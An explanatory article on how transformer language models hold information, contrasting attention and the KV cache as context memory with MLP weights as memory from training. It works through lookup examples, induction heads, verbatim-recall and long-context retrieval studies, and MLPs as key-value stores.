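# Attention as Short-Term Memory of the Context and MLPs as Long-Term Memory of Training in Language Models

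## What the two-memory description says

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, which predict how a text continues. Researchers and textbooks often describe it as having two memories. Attention, which compares each word with earlier ones, serves as a short-term memory of the current text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call "feed-forward layers", serve as a long-term memory of what the model learned in training.

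A short prompt calls on both:

> Anna keeps her keys in the blue tin. She lives in the capital of Poland, which is

A capable model continues with "Warsaw". The prompt does not contain that word, so the model must have learned it in training. If the text then continues with "and on her way out she takes her keys from the", the natural continuation is "blue tin". The model has to get this from the prompt, because Anna is invented and no training text mentions her keys. Changing the blue tin to a red jar in the prompt changes the answer about the keys but leaves "Warsaw" the same.

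### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running vector at a token's position is called the residual stream. If $h$ is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then it leaves the layer as

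$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h) + \text{MLP}\big(h + \text{attention}(h)\big)$$

The formula leaves out some normalization steps, which keep the numbers in a steady range. After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention is the only part of the formula that moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every position $t$ by three learned matrices. The products are a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The head then compares the current query with the keys of all positions up to the current one:

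$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the key vectors. The query works like a search term, the keys like labels and the values like the contents they label. Since the numbers $a_{tj}$ add up to one, the output $y_t$ is a weighted average of the values, with the best-matching positions counting most. A fourth matrix turns the outputs of all heads into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The usual name for the $a_{tj}$, "attention weights", can be confusing because the model computes them afresh for every text, whereas weights in the ordinary sense are the numbers that training fixes.

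The MLP has a simpler job description. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard form as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. Llama, Mistral and other recent models use a variant with a third matrix. In either form the MLP works on one position at a time. If it needs the word "capital" in order to do something useful at "Poland", attention must already have brought a trace of "capital" there.

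All these matrices, in both attention and MLPs, are weights. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use, however much text the model reads. The activations do change. These are all the numbers the model computes as it runs, including the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and the output of $\sigma$. Most activations are used once and discarded, but the model uses the keys and values again for every later token, so the software stores them in the KV cache. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes this as a growing memory, where the model appends a key and a value for each new token, without compressing anything, and retrieves by similarity.

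*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) counts $4d^2$ weights for attention and $8d^2$ for the MLP in a typical layer, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream vector, so MLPs have about two-thirds of the weights. The model in the paper had 16 layers and $d = 1024$. By this count, its layers contain about 201 million weights, 134 million of them in MLPs. Processing text does not change that number, but it would add $2 \times 16 \times 1024 = 32{,}768$ numbers to the KV cache with every token. A text of 6,144 tokens (if the model accepted one that long) would put as many numbers into the cache as there are weights in the layers, so the short-term memory is not necessarily small.

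### What the description claims, and who uses it

In the two-memory description, a language model's context memory is everything it can use because it is in the current text. This information reaches the output through attention, and the model loses it when the run ends or the text moves out of range. The model's parametric memory is everything it can use because training wrote it into the weights. This information is stored in the MLPs and stays there until someone changes the weights.

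The closest published version of this description comes from Google. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. A model likewise has the text in its context window and the knowledge in its MLPs, which stopped growing when pre-training ended, and nothing passes from the window into the MLPs. The paper also contrasts the two by how often they update. The frequency is infinite for attention, which computes a new result for each token, and zero for MLPs. The amnesia comparison is an analogy used to motivate a new design, not a measurement of where a trained transformer keeps its facts.

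Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tried to measure it in very small models. They trained transformers with a single attention layer on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Random bits have no pattern, so a model can predict them well only by memorizing them. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the models had forgotten the old set. When the researchers restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the old sequences rose above chance again. That fits the claim that MLPs store the sequences, but "above chance" is a modest result. Recall may have been limited because the old MLP was receiving input from an attention layer that had since changed. Attention was also necessary for learning, since models in which it passed on no information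 about the sequence failed to learn the sequences at all.

Other papers divide short-term from long-term memory differently. *InfiniteICL* (Cao, Cai and Lam, 2025) calls the context short-term memory and the parameters (another word for the weights) long-term memory, without assigning either to a component. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counts KV caches and activations as short-term memory, and both stored text and the knowledge in the parameters as long-term memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar definition that contrasts parameters with activations and the KV cache. It leaves open which parameters hold the knowledge, and presents two rival hypotheses, one for MLPs and one for attention. The papers therefore share the contrast between weights and activations, but the further claim that the relevant weights are those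 of the MLPs needs separate evidence.

"Long-term memory" does not always refer to what a model learned in training. In *Titans*, attention is the short-term memory, as in the two-memory description, but the "long-term memory" is an extra module that stores earlier parts of the context as the model reads. *Titans* uses "persistent memory" for what stays fixed after training. In *MemOnce* (2026), a memory system for language models, the long-term part consists of stored blocks that the system retrieves and places next to a short-term window. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class the KV cache as short-term and the fixed-size running state of a recurrent network as long-term, because a compressed summary can span a very long text. Their survey leaves out the ordinary weights of attention and MLPs.

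### Where the vocabulary comes from

Before the transformer, textbooks already described short-term and long-term memory in recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a running state. A university course page, *Long Short-Term Memory*, explains that the activations form a short-term memory because they depend on recent input, while the weights form a long-term memory because they change much more slowly. By this usage, the matrices inside an attention layer would be long-term memory, and the activations inside an MLP would be short-term memory.

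Memory networks, a family of models from the middle of the 2010s, attached the word "memory" to something else, namely a separate store that the network could search. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, gave their model little stories in which, for example, Sam picks up an apple, walks into another room and drops it, and then asked where the apple was. The model turned each sentence $i$ of the story into a vector $m_i$ for matching and a vector $c_i$ for output. It compared the question $u$ with all of them and added the result to the question:

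$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

This is very nearly what an attention layer does today, including the addition at the end. The lookup could run several times in a row. On questions that needed two sentences from the story, the error was 62.0% with one lookup and 15.6% with two. Sukhbaatar and colleagues called the store a long-term memory, although it held at most the 50 most recent sentences of the input.

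Within a decade, the label for much the same operation changed from "long-term" to "short-term" memory, most likely because each paper compared it with something different. In 2015 the comparison was with the running state of a recurrent network, which tends to lose information over long stretches, so a searchable list of 50 sentences looked durable. *Titans* compared attention with a module for texts of more than two million tokens, which made attention look short-term.

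The older networks also did not limit the store to one kind of content. *Hierarchical Memory Networks for Answer Selection on Unknown Words* (2016) describes the first memory network as reading and writing a long-term memory component, and *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) says such components can hold common-sense facts about the world and the last few turns of a dialogue. In Anna's case, the same list could have held both the capital of Poland and the location of the keys.

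Transformers split the work between two kinds of layer, and researchers gradually came to call both "memory". According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had pointed out that one can read the MLP as a store of keys and values. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) built on this observation in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removing the MLPs and giving each attention head extra keys and values that did not come from the text. The model learned these "persistent vectors" during training, and the heads searched them together with the keys and values of the context. This model did about as well as ordinary transformers on standard tests of language modeling. A year later, Geva and colleagues studied which patterns the MLP keys respond to in unmodified transformers, and their paper did much to establish the current use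 of "memory" for MLPs.

### Source, component and duration

The two-memory description combines three distinctions that are easier to handle apart.

A piece of information comes from the context if the text contained it, and otherwise from training. "Blue tin" came from the context and "Warsaw" from training. Changing the text can also change an answer that comes from training. Replacing "Poland" with "Hungary" turns "Warsaw" into "Budapest", though the text contains neither capital.

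The component is the part of the network, attention or MLP, that carries the information. An experimenter cannot tell which one it is from the output alone and has to block or replace part of the model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their old MLP weights.

Duration is how long the information remains available. In a new session, the model can still name the capital of Poland, but it has no information about Anna's keys unless someone supplies the sentence again.

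If the description were exactly right, information from the context would always be held in attention and last for one run, and information from training would always be held in MLPs and be permanent. Only the first two rows of the table fit this pattern.

| Item | Source | Component | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached keys and values at "blue tin" | Context | Attention | One run |
| MLP weights that help to produce "Warsaw" | Training | MLP | Until the weights change |
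| Attention's own matrices | Training | Attention | Until the weights change |
| Persistent vectors (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2019) | Training | Attention | Until the weights change |
| MLP activations at "Poland" | Both | MLP | One run |
| Upper-layer keys and values cached at "Poland" | Both | Attention | One run |

Attention's lookup depends on its own trained weights, which are about a third of the total in the count by Geva and colleagues. The sentence about the tin supplies the words, but training shaped the matrices that make a query at "takes her keys from the" match a key several words back. *Nested Learning* also accounts for this by assigning the infinite frequency to the lookup itself and grouping the query, key and value matrices with the slowly learned parts.

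The MLP activations are mixed for the opposite reason. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ come from training, but the input $x$ comes from the text and determines which stored associations become active. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical sentence prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the units in each MLP.

The last row follows from the update formula. The tenth layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, to which nine MLPs have already added their output. The cache entry for "Poland" can therefore contain information about Poland that was not in the prompt. So if an experimenter stops the model from attending to "Poland" and "Warsaw" disappears from the output, that does not prove that Warsaw came from the prompt, because attention may have been carrying information that an MLP added.

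## How attention stores and retrieves what is in the context

A few small numbers are enough to follow an attention head's lookup from the query to the output.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose the text about Anna has reached "she takes her keys from the", and the model should now predict "blue". Take a head whose vectors have four numbers each (real heads often use 64 or 128). The head multiplies the residual stream at the last position by its query matrix and gets $q = (2, 2, 0, 0)$. The cache already holds a key for every earlier token. Three of them will do here:

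| Earlier token | Key $k$ | $q \cdot k$ | Score | $\exp(\text{score})$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.94 |
| Poland | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 |
| Anna | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

To get $q \cdot k$, the head multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, 58.32. (Because of rounding, the weights in the table add up to 1.01.)

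If the values stored at the three tokens are $(10,0,0,0)$, $(0,10,0,0)$ and $(0,0,10,0)$, the head's output is

$$0.936\,(10,0,0,0) + 0.047\,(0,10,0,0) + 0.017\,(0,0,10,0) = (9.36,\ 0.47,\ 0.17,\ 0)$$

This is mostly the value from "blue", with small contributions from the other two, so adding it to the residual stream can raise the probability of "blue".

The numbers are invented, but real heads work the same way. A query matches a key because the two are similar, wherever the key is in the text. The result is always a blend of values, since no weight is exactly zero. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes keys as roles and values as the fillers of those roles. On this reading, a head retrieves a filler cleanly only if the keys hardly overlap and the weights concentrate on a few positions. Otherwise, it retrieves a mixture of fillers, and the model may assign an item to the wrong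 role.

### The KV cache as the store

The KV cache spares the model from computing the keys and values of the whole text again for each new token, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever", since in the basic design nothing overwrites an entry, and gives its size in bytes as

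$$B = 2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d_h \cdot s \cdot w$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ the length of each key or value vector, $s$ the number of tokens and $w$ the bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, one token takes $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680$ bytes. If "Anna keeps her keys in the blue tin." splits into nine tokens (eight words and a full stop), its 36 characters take up almost 3 MB of cache. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model's weights. The cache would be larger than the weights beyond about 427,000 tokens.

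The size of the cache depends heavily on the design of the attention layers. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads per layer, but they share eight sets of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. DeepSeek-V3 mainly stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which it can recover the keys and values for all the heads. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B. In all these models, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

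How long context memory lasts depends a good deal on whoever runs the model. The software normally frees the cache when the run ends, but a provider can keep it between the turns of a conversation. Many systems also reuse the entries for a shared opening, such as a standard set of instructions, across requests. Other systems delete entries early. StreamingLLM, which Singh describes, keeps only the entries for the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, so the model cannot retrieve anything from the tokens in between.

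### What an entry contains

Three megabytes is a lot for 36 characters, and the reason is that the cache does not hold the bare text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a sum, which makes the contents of an entry easy to write down. If $e_j$ is the token's own vector and $a_j^{(m)}$ and $f_j^{(m)}$ are what attention and the MLP added in layer $m$, then layer $\ell$ caches

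$$k_j^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)} x_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)} x_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad x_j^{(\ell)} = e_j + \sum_{m<\ell}\left(a_j^{(m)} + f_j^{(m)}\right)$$

Training therefore affects the cache entry in two ways, through the weights $W_K$ and $W_V$ and through the MLP outputs $f_j$. The sum is empty only in the first layer, where the entry depends only on the token and perhaps its position. Compression does not change this, since the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also defines the cached vector as a trained matrix times the layer's input.

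In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that use such interpreted entries. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word from earlier in the text, some heads attend to "ane" and help retrieve the whole word. Since "ane" means nothing by itself, its entry must contain information the model combined from all three pieces.

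An entry can only reflect the text up to its own position. The model writes the entries for "blue tin" before any question about the keys appears and does not revise them afterwards, so it has to store the sentence in a form that is useful for many possible continuations.

### Induction heads

After writing "blue", the model has to continue with "tin". This is an instance of a general pattern: the text contains A followed by B, then A appears again, and B is a good guess for what comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs complete the pattern, and named the heads that do it induction heads. The mechanism needs one head in each layer:

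1. In the first layer, a head at every position attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The residual stream at "tin" now contains both "tin" and "the token before this was blue".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the copied part. The key at "tin" therefore works as a label for "comes after blue".
3. At the second "blue", the head's query matches keys with that label, so the head attends to "tin".
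4. The value at "tin" carries the token itself, and the head's output raises the probability of "tin".

The first layer is necessary because the token to match is A, but the token to copy is B, which follows it. A single layer that matched an earlier "blue" would copy "blue" instead of the token after it. If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

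Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test for models of any size. They show the model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, word statistics learned in training can't help, and the weights supply only the procedure, which the model applies to pairs of tokens it never saw together in training.

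Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In the 34 transformers they analyzed, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of this improvement. They acknowledge that their evidence for large models with MLPs is mainly correlational. The 2025 paper *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two kinds are correlated, so the correlations between induction heads and in-context learning in large models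 may partly reflect the effect of function vector heads.

Feucht and colleagues divided induction heads into token heads, which copy text one token at a time, and concept heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. When they disabled the concept heads of Llama-2-7b, the model got worse at translating a list of words but could still copy the list. When they disabled the token heads instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, dropping the words "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to" into "comments on". The results for another model, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear-cut.

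### Exact words or gist

Researchers can also use a model's output probabilities to test whether it can retrieve exact words. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) wrote short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and then reads the list again. The second list repeated the first exactly, reordered its nouns or used new ones. The researchers measured surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives to the actual next word, and divided the average for the second list by the average for the first. A model that retrieves nothing scores about 100%.

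GPT-2 (a transformer from 2019) was given a list of ten arbitrary nouns, followed later by a second list. Its surprisal, which is lower for words it predicts better, was 2% as high on the second list as on the first when the list was repeated exactly, 58% when the same nouns came in a different order, and 96% when the nouns were new. At 2%, a noun with a surprisal of 15 bits in the first list (a probability of about 1 in 33,000) would have a surprisal of 0.3 bits in the second (a probability of about 81%). GPT-2 predicted the repeated nouns much better when their order was unchanged, which shows that it had retrieved the order as well as the words.

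For comparison, Armeni and colleagues tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with a running state of fixed size. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by only 5%, and only if the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. With four tokens between the lists, surprisal fell by 5% for three arbitrary nouns and by 12% for three related ones. The LSTM had stored only rough information about the kind of words on the list, mostly about those near the start of the list.

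GPT-2 had learned from far more text than the LSTM, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of the architecture. A transformer trained on the same Wikipedia articles as the LSTM scored 88% on repeated lists, 92% on reordered ones and 99% on new ones. This was well short of GPT-2 but still better than the LSTM, even though the LSTM had more weights. An untrained transformer retrieved nothing, so although attention makes exact retrieval possible, the model has to learn it in training.

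Armeni and colleagues shuffled the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices in every layer and confirmed that the model needed its attention. The score for repeated lists of related nouns, where lower means better recall, rose from 3% to 90%, and the order of the nouns no longer affected it. The test is imprecise, because this shuffling must disturb much else in the model.

Two years later, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, repeated the test with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. At the end of training, every model with more than 31 million weights retrieved the lists almost perfectly. The ability appeared suddenly after about 1 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and in the larger models it leveled off at around 4 billion. For a while the models did better with concrete nouns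 like "whisky" than with abstract ones like "respite". This advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of training in all but the two smallest models.

### How well models use long texts

The longest gap in the 2022 noun-list experiment was 435 tokens. Current models accept far longer texts, though they may not be able to find everything in them. *The Memory Problem*, a 2026 newsletter essay, lists advertised limits between 400,000 and ten million tokens.

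The widely used NoLiMa test hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks about it in different words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Connecting the two requires a fact learned in training, that the opera house is in Dresden. For attention to find the sentence, either the cache entries for the opera house must already contain information about the city, or the query must contain information about the opera house. Otherwise, the lookup misses the sentence even though it is in the cache.

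*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy by length for two small open models, on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering task called QA-1:

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
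| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Both models lose some accuracy on QA-1 as the text gets longer, and far more on NoLiMa. They already do badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, so length is only part of the problem. Larger models also did poorly on NoLiMa. *The Memory Problem* reports that 11 of the 12 models in the original test had lost more than half of their short-text performance by 32,000 tokens.

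Models also retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from its ends, as Liu and colleagues showed in work that *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) summarizes. *General Decision Models* found the same in three recent models, Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. In texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle, where Jev dropped to 80.4%.

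Other models show a much larger effect, or none. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared accuracy on math problems placed in the middle of a long text with accuracy on problems placed at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash scored 12 percentage points lower in the middle at 8,000 tokens and 88 points lower at 64,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing at any length, and Kimi k2.5 lost at most 6 points. Weakness in the middle is therefore common, but using attention does not make it unavoidable, at least on this task and up to 64,000 tokens.

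One reason for the losses is that the softmax divides the attention weight among all the tokens in the context. In the worked example, a token with a score of 4 got 94% of the weight against two other tokens. Against 32,000 tokens with a score of 0, it would get 0.17%, and it would need a score of about 10.4 to keep half of the weight. Treating this thinning as a fundamental constraint, as *The Memory Problem* does, seems too strong, because the necessary score grows only with the logarithm of the context length, and training can teach a head to produce higher scores.

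Passages similar to the one with the answer interfere with retrieval more than random passages do, since their keys also score well against the query. *UNREAL* (2026) always kept the passage with the answer in the text and added either passages that a search had picked as relevant to the question or the same number of random ones. The relevant passages lowered NoLiMa scores more, and the gap widened as more passages were added.

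It is less clear whether models fail to find the right passage or find it and then fail to use it. Two recent papers take opposite positions in their titles, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) and *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026). The 2026 paper has a sensible test for telling the two failures apart. It extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer.

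### Comparison with human short-term memory

The label "short-term" suits the cache mainly because its entries usually disappear when a session ends. In most other ways, the cache is quite unlike the short-term memory that psychologists study.

Attention can hold far more than human short-term memory. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind, and they do worse as a list gets longer. GPT-2 retrieved ten nouns about as well as three, and a current model can store hundreds of thousands of tokens in its cache. Zhoubian and colleagues call the cache short-term for a different reason. It stores each token separately and with little compression, so extending it forever would take too many computing resources.

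The cache is also more exact than the LSTM's memory. Readers tend to remember a text's meaning but forget its exact wording, and the LSTM was more like them than GPT-2 was. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak cite an experiment by Vaidya and colleagues in which people and GPT-2 predicted the next word in repeated passages. GPT-2's performance diverged from people's as the passages repeated, but came closer to theirs when the researchers biased its attention toward recent text.

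Human short-term memories fade within seconds unless something keeps them active, though psychologists disagree about whether time or interference causes this. A model's cache entries don't change with time, and GPT-2's recall was about as good after 435 tokens as after 26. Searching a longer text is harder because more keys compete, which looks more like interference than decay. Like language models, people tend to recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but the causes may differ.

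A cache entry persists without the repetition people use to keep a phone number in mind. If the model restates a fact as it writes, the old entry stays the same and the model adds new ones near the end of the text, where retrieval tends to be most reliable.

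## How MLP weights store associations learned in training

An MLP's formula is nearly the same as that of an attention lookup, even though an MLP takes no input from other positions and has no cache to search.

### The MLP as a set of keys and values

Each row of an MLP's first matrix, $W_1$, belongs to one neuron, which takes the dot product of its row with the input $x$ and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the result. The second matrix, $W_2$, has one column per neuron. Multiplying $W_2$ by the neurons' outputs means scaling each column by the output of its neuron and adding up the columns. If $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$, then

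$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons. (The formula leaves out the biases, which are constants that training also sets.)

The output of an attention head is likewise a sum of values, each scaled by how well its key matches a query. In the MLP, $x$ itself is the query. The remaining differences are these:

| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
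| Keys and values | Computed from the text | Fixed by training |
| Number of pairs | One per token so far | The same for every text, often several thousand |
| Scaling of the values | Softmax, so the weights add up to one | A separate nonlinearity for each neuron |
| If no key matches | Still returns an average of values | Can return almost nothing |

In the earlier lookup example, the softmax turned scores of 4, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. An MLP whose $f$ only sets negative numbers to zero would scale its values by 4, 1 and 0. Adding 32,000 more keys to the MLP would not change these numbers, whereas in attention every new key takes some weight from the others.

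The MLPs of Llama and similar models have a third matrix, which gives each neuron a second row $g_i$. The neuron scales its value by $(k_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) interpret the extra factor as a gate that amplifies or suppresses the match with the key.

The key-value formula is exact, but it holds for every MLP of this shape, including one with random weights or one that has learned to add numbers, so it doesn't show that MLPs store knowledge. Showing that requires finding out what the keys of a trained model respond to and what the values do.

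Sukhbaatar and colleagues relied on the formula alone when they replaced MLPs with persistent vectors in 2019. If $f$ is a softmax over all the neurons, the MLP becomes an attention layer whose keys and values are weights. With $N$ learned pairs, each head's lists of keys and values become:

$$[\,W_K x_1, \ldots, W_K x_T,\ m_1, \ldots, m_N\,], \qquad [\,W_V x_1, \ldots, W_V x_T,\ n_1, \ldots, n_N\,]$$

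A single softmax covers both the pairs from the text and the pairs learned in training, so they compete for attention. A model with 2,048 learned pairs per layer and 114 million weights in total needed 1.08 bits per character to predict a standard set of Wikipedia text, compared with 1.07 for an ordinary transformer with 209 million weights.

The variants they tried give evidence about how strictly a model should separate the two memories. The model did poorly without any persistent vectors, and it did worse when those vectors had their own softmax than when they shared one with the text. Reserving half of the heads for the text and half for the persistent vectors did not work well either, though that comparison isn't quite fair because it left half of the persistent vectors unused.

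### Linear associative memory and interference

The simplest way to store pairs of keys and values in weights has no nonlinearity at all. A linear associative memory is a single matrix

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

where $v_i k_i^\top$ is the matrix that contains every product of a number in $v_i$ and a number in $k_i$. To look up $k_j$, one multiplies $M$ by it:

$$M k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

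If the keys have length one, the first term is exactly the stored value $v_j$. The sum that follows is interference from the other stored values, each weighted by its key's overlap with $k_j$. Interference disappears if the keys are at right angles to each other, but vectors of $d$ numbers allow only $d$ such keys.

Suppose the key $(1, 0)$ stands for "capital of Poland" and its value $(1, 0)$ raises the probability of "Warsaw". The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ stands for "capital of Hungary", with the value $(0, 1)$ for "Budapest". The keys overlap, as they probably would in a real model, since both phrases are about capitals. The memory is

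$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the Polish key returns $(1, 0.6)$, which is the right value plus 0.6 of the wrong one.

An MLP can remove the unwanted part with a threshold. Suppose each fact has its own neuron and $f(s) = \max(0, s - 0.6)$. A real MLP computes this by adding a bias of $-0.6$ and then setting negative numbers to zero. The Polish key matches its own neuron with a score of 1 and the Hungarian neuron with 0.6, so the neurons output 0.4 and 0, and the MLP returns $(0.4, 0)$. This output is weaker, but larger values in $W_2$ can make up for that.

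With two facts, "Warsaw" leads "Budapest" by 0.4 with or without the threshold, so the model would give the right answer. The threshold matters more when many small overlaps add up. If three other keys each overlapped with the Polish key by 0.4 and all had the same wrong value, the linear memory would return 1.2 of the wrong value and 1 of the right one. With the threshold, none of the three would contribute.

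A threshold offers less protection when the query is imprecise. If attention supplies $(0.96, 0.28)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0.96 and 0.8, the MLP returns $(0.36, 0.2)$, and the gap between the two outputs shrinks to 0.16.

### What trained keys and values respond to

In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues examined the keys of a model with 247 million weights, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. The model's 16 MLPs have 4,096 neurons each, for a total of 65,536 keys, and the researchers picked ten at random from every layer. For each of these 160 keys, they ran every training sentence through the model word by word and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated the key's neuron. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

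The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, patterns based on topic or meaning were more common, such as text about television shows or text that breaks off in the middle of a range of times.

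Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for each possible next token, which showed which token the value favored most. They compared this token with the one that followed the sentence beginning that most activated the corresponding neuron. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

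In every layer, the token that the MLP's whole output scored highest differed from every individual neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases. When it did match a neuron's top token, it was often a common word like "the" or "of".

These results fit the description of an MLP as a store of patterns and likely continuations, but they provide little evidence about whether it stores facts. A key for text ending in "substitutes" captures a regularity of language, and none of the tests included factual questions. The students also saw only the 25 strongest matches out of many millions. Since a typical text activates hundreds of neurons per layer, most activations must be much weaker than these, and a neuron's strongest matches may not represent its usual behavior.

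A value can be useful without favoring the exact next token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the 30 tokens each value favored most. If a neuron adds $m v$ to the residual stream $x$, and $e_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, then

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$$

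Each neuron multiplies the probability of every token by some factor, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. One value vector in GPT-2 favored "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and similar words. Annotators assigned 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In the WikiText-103 model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The random vectors are a useful baseline because people can find patterns in almost any list of words.

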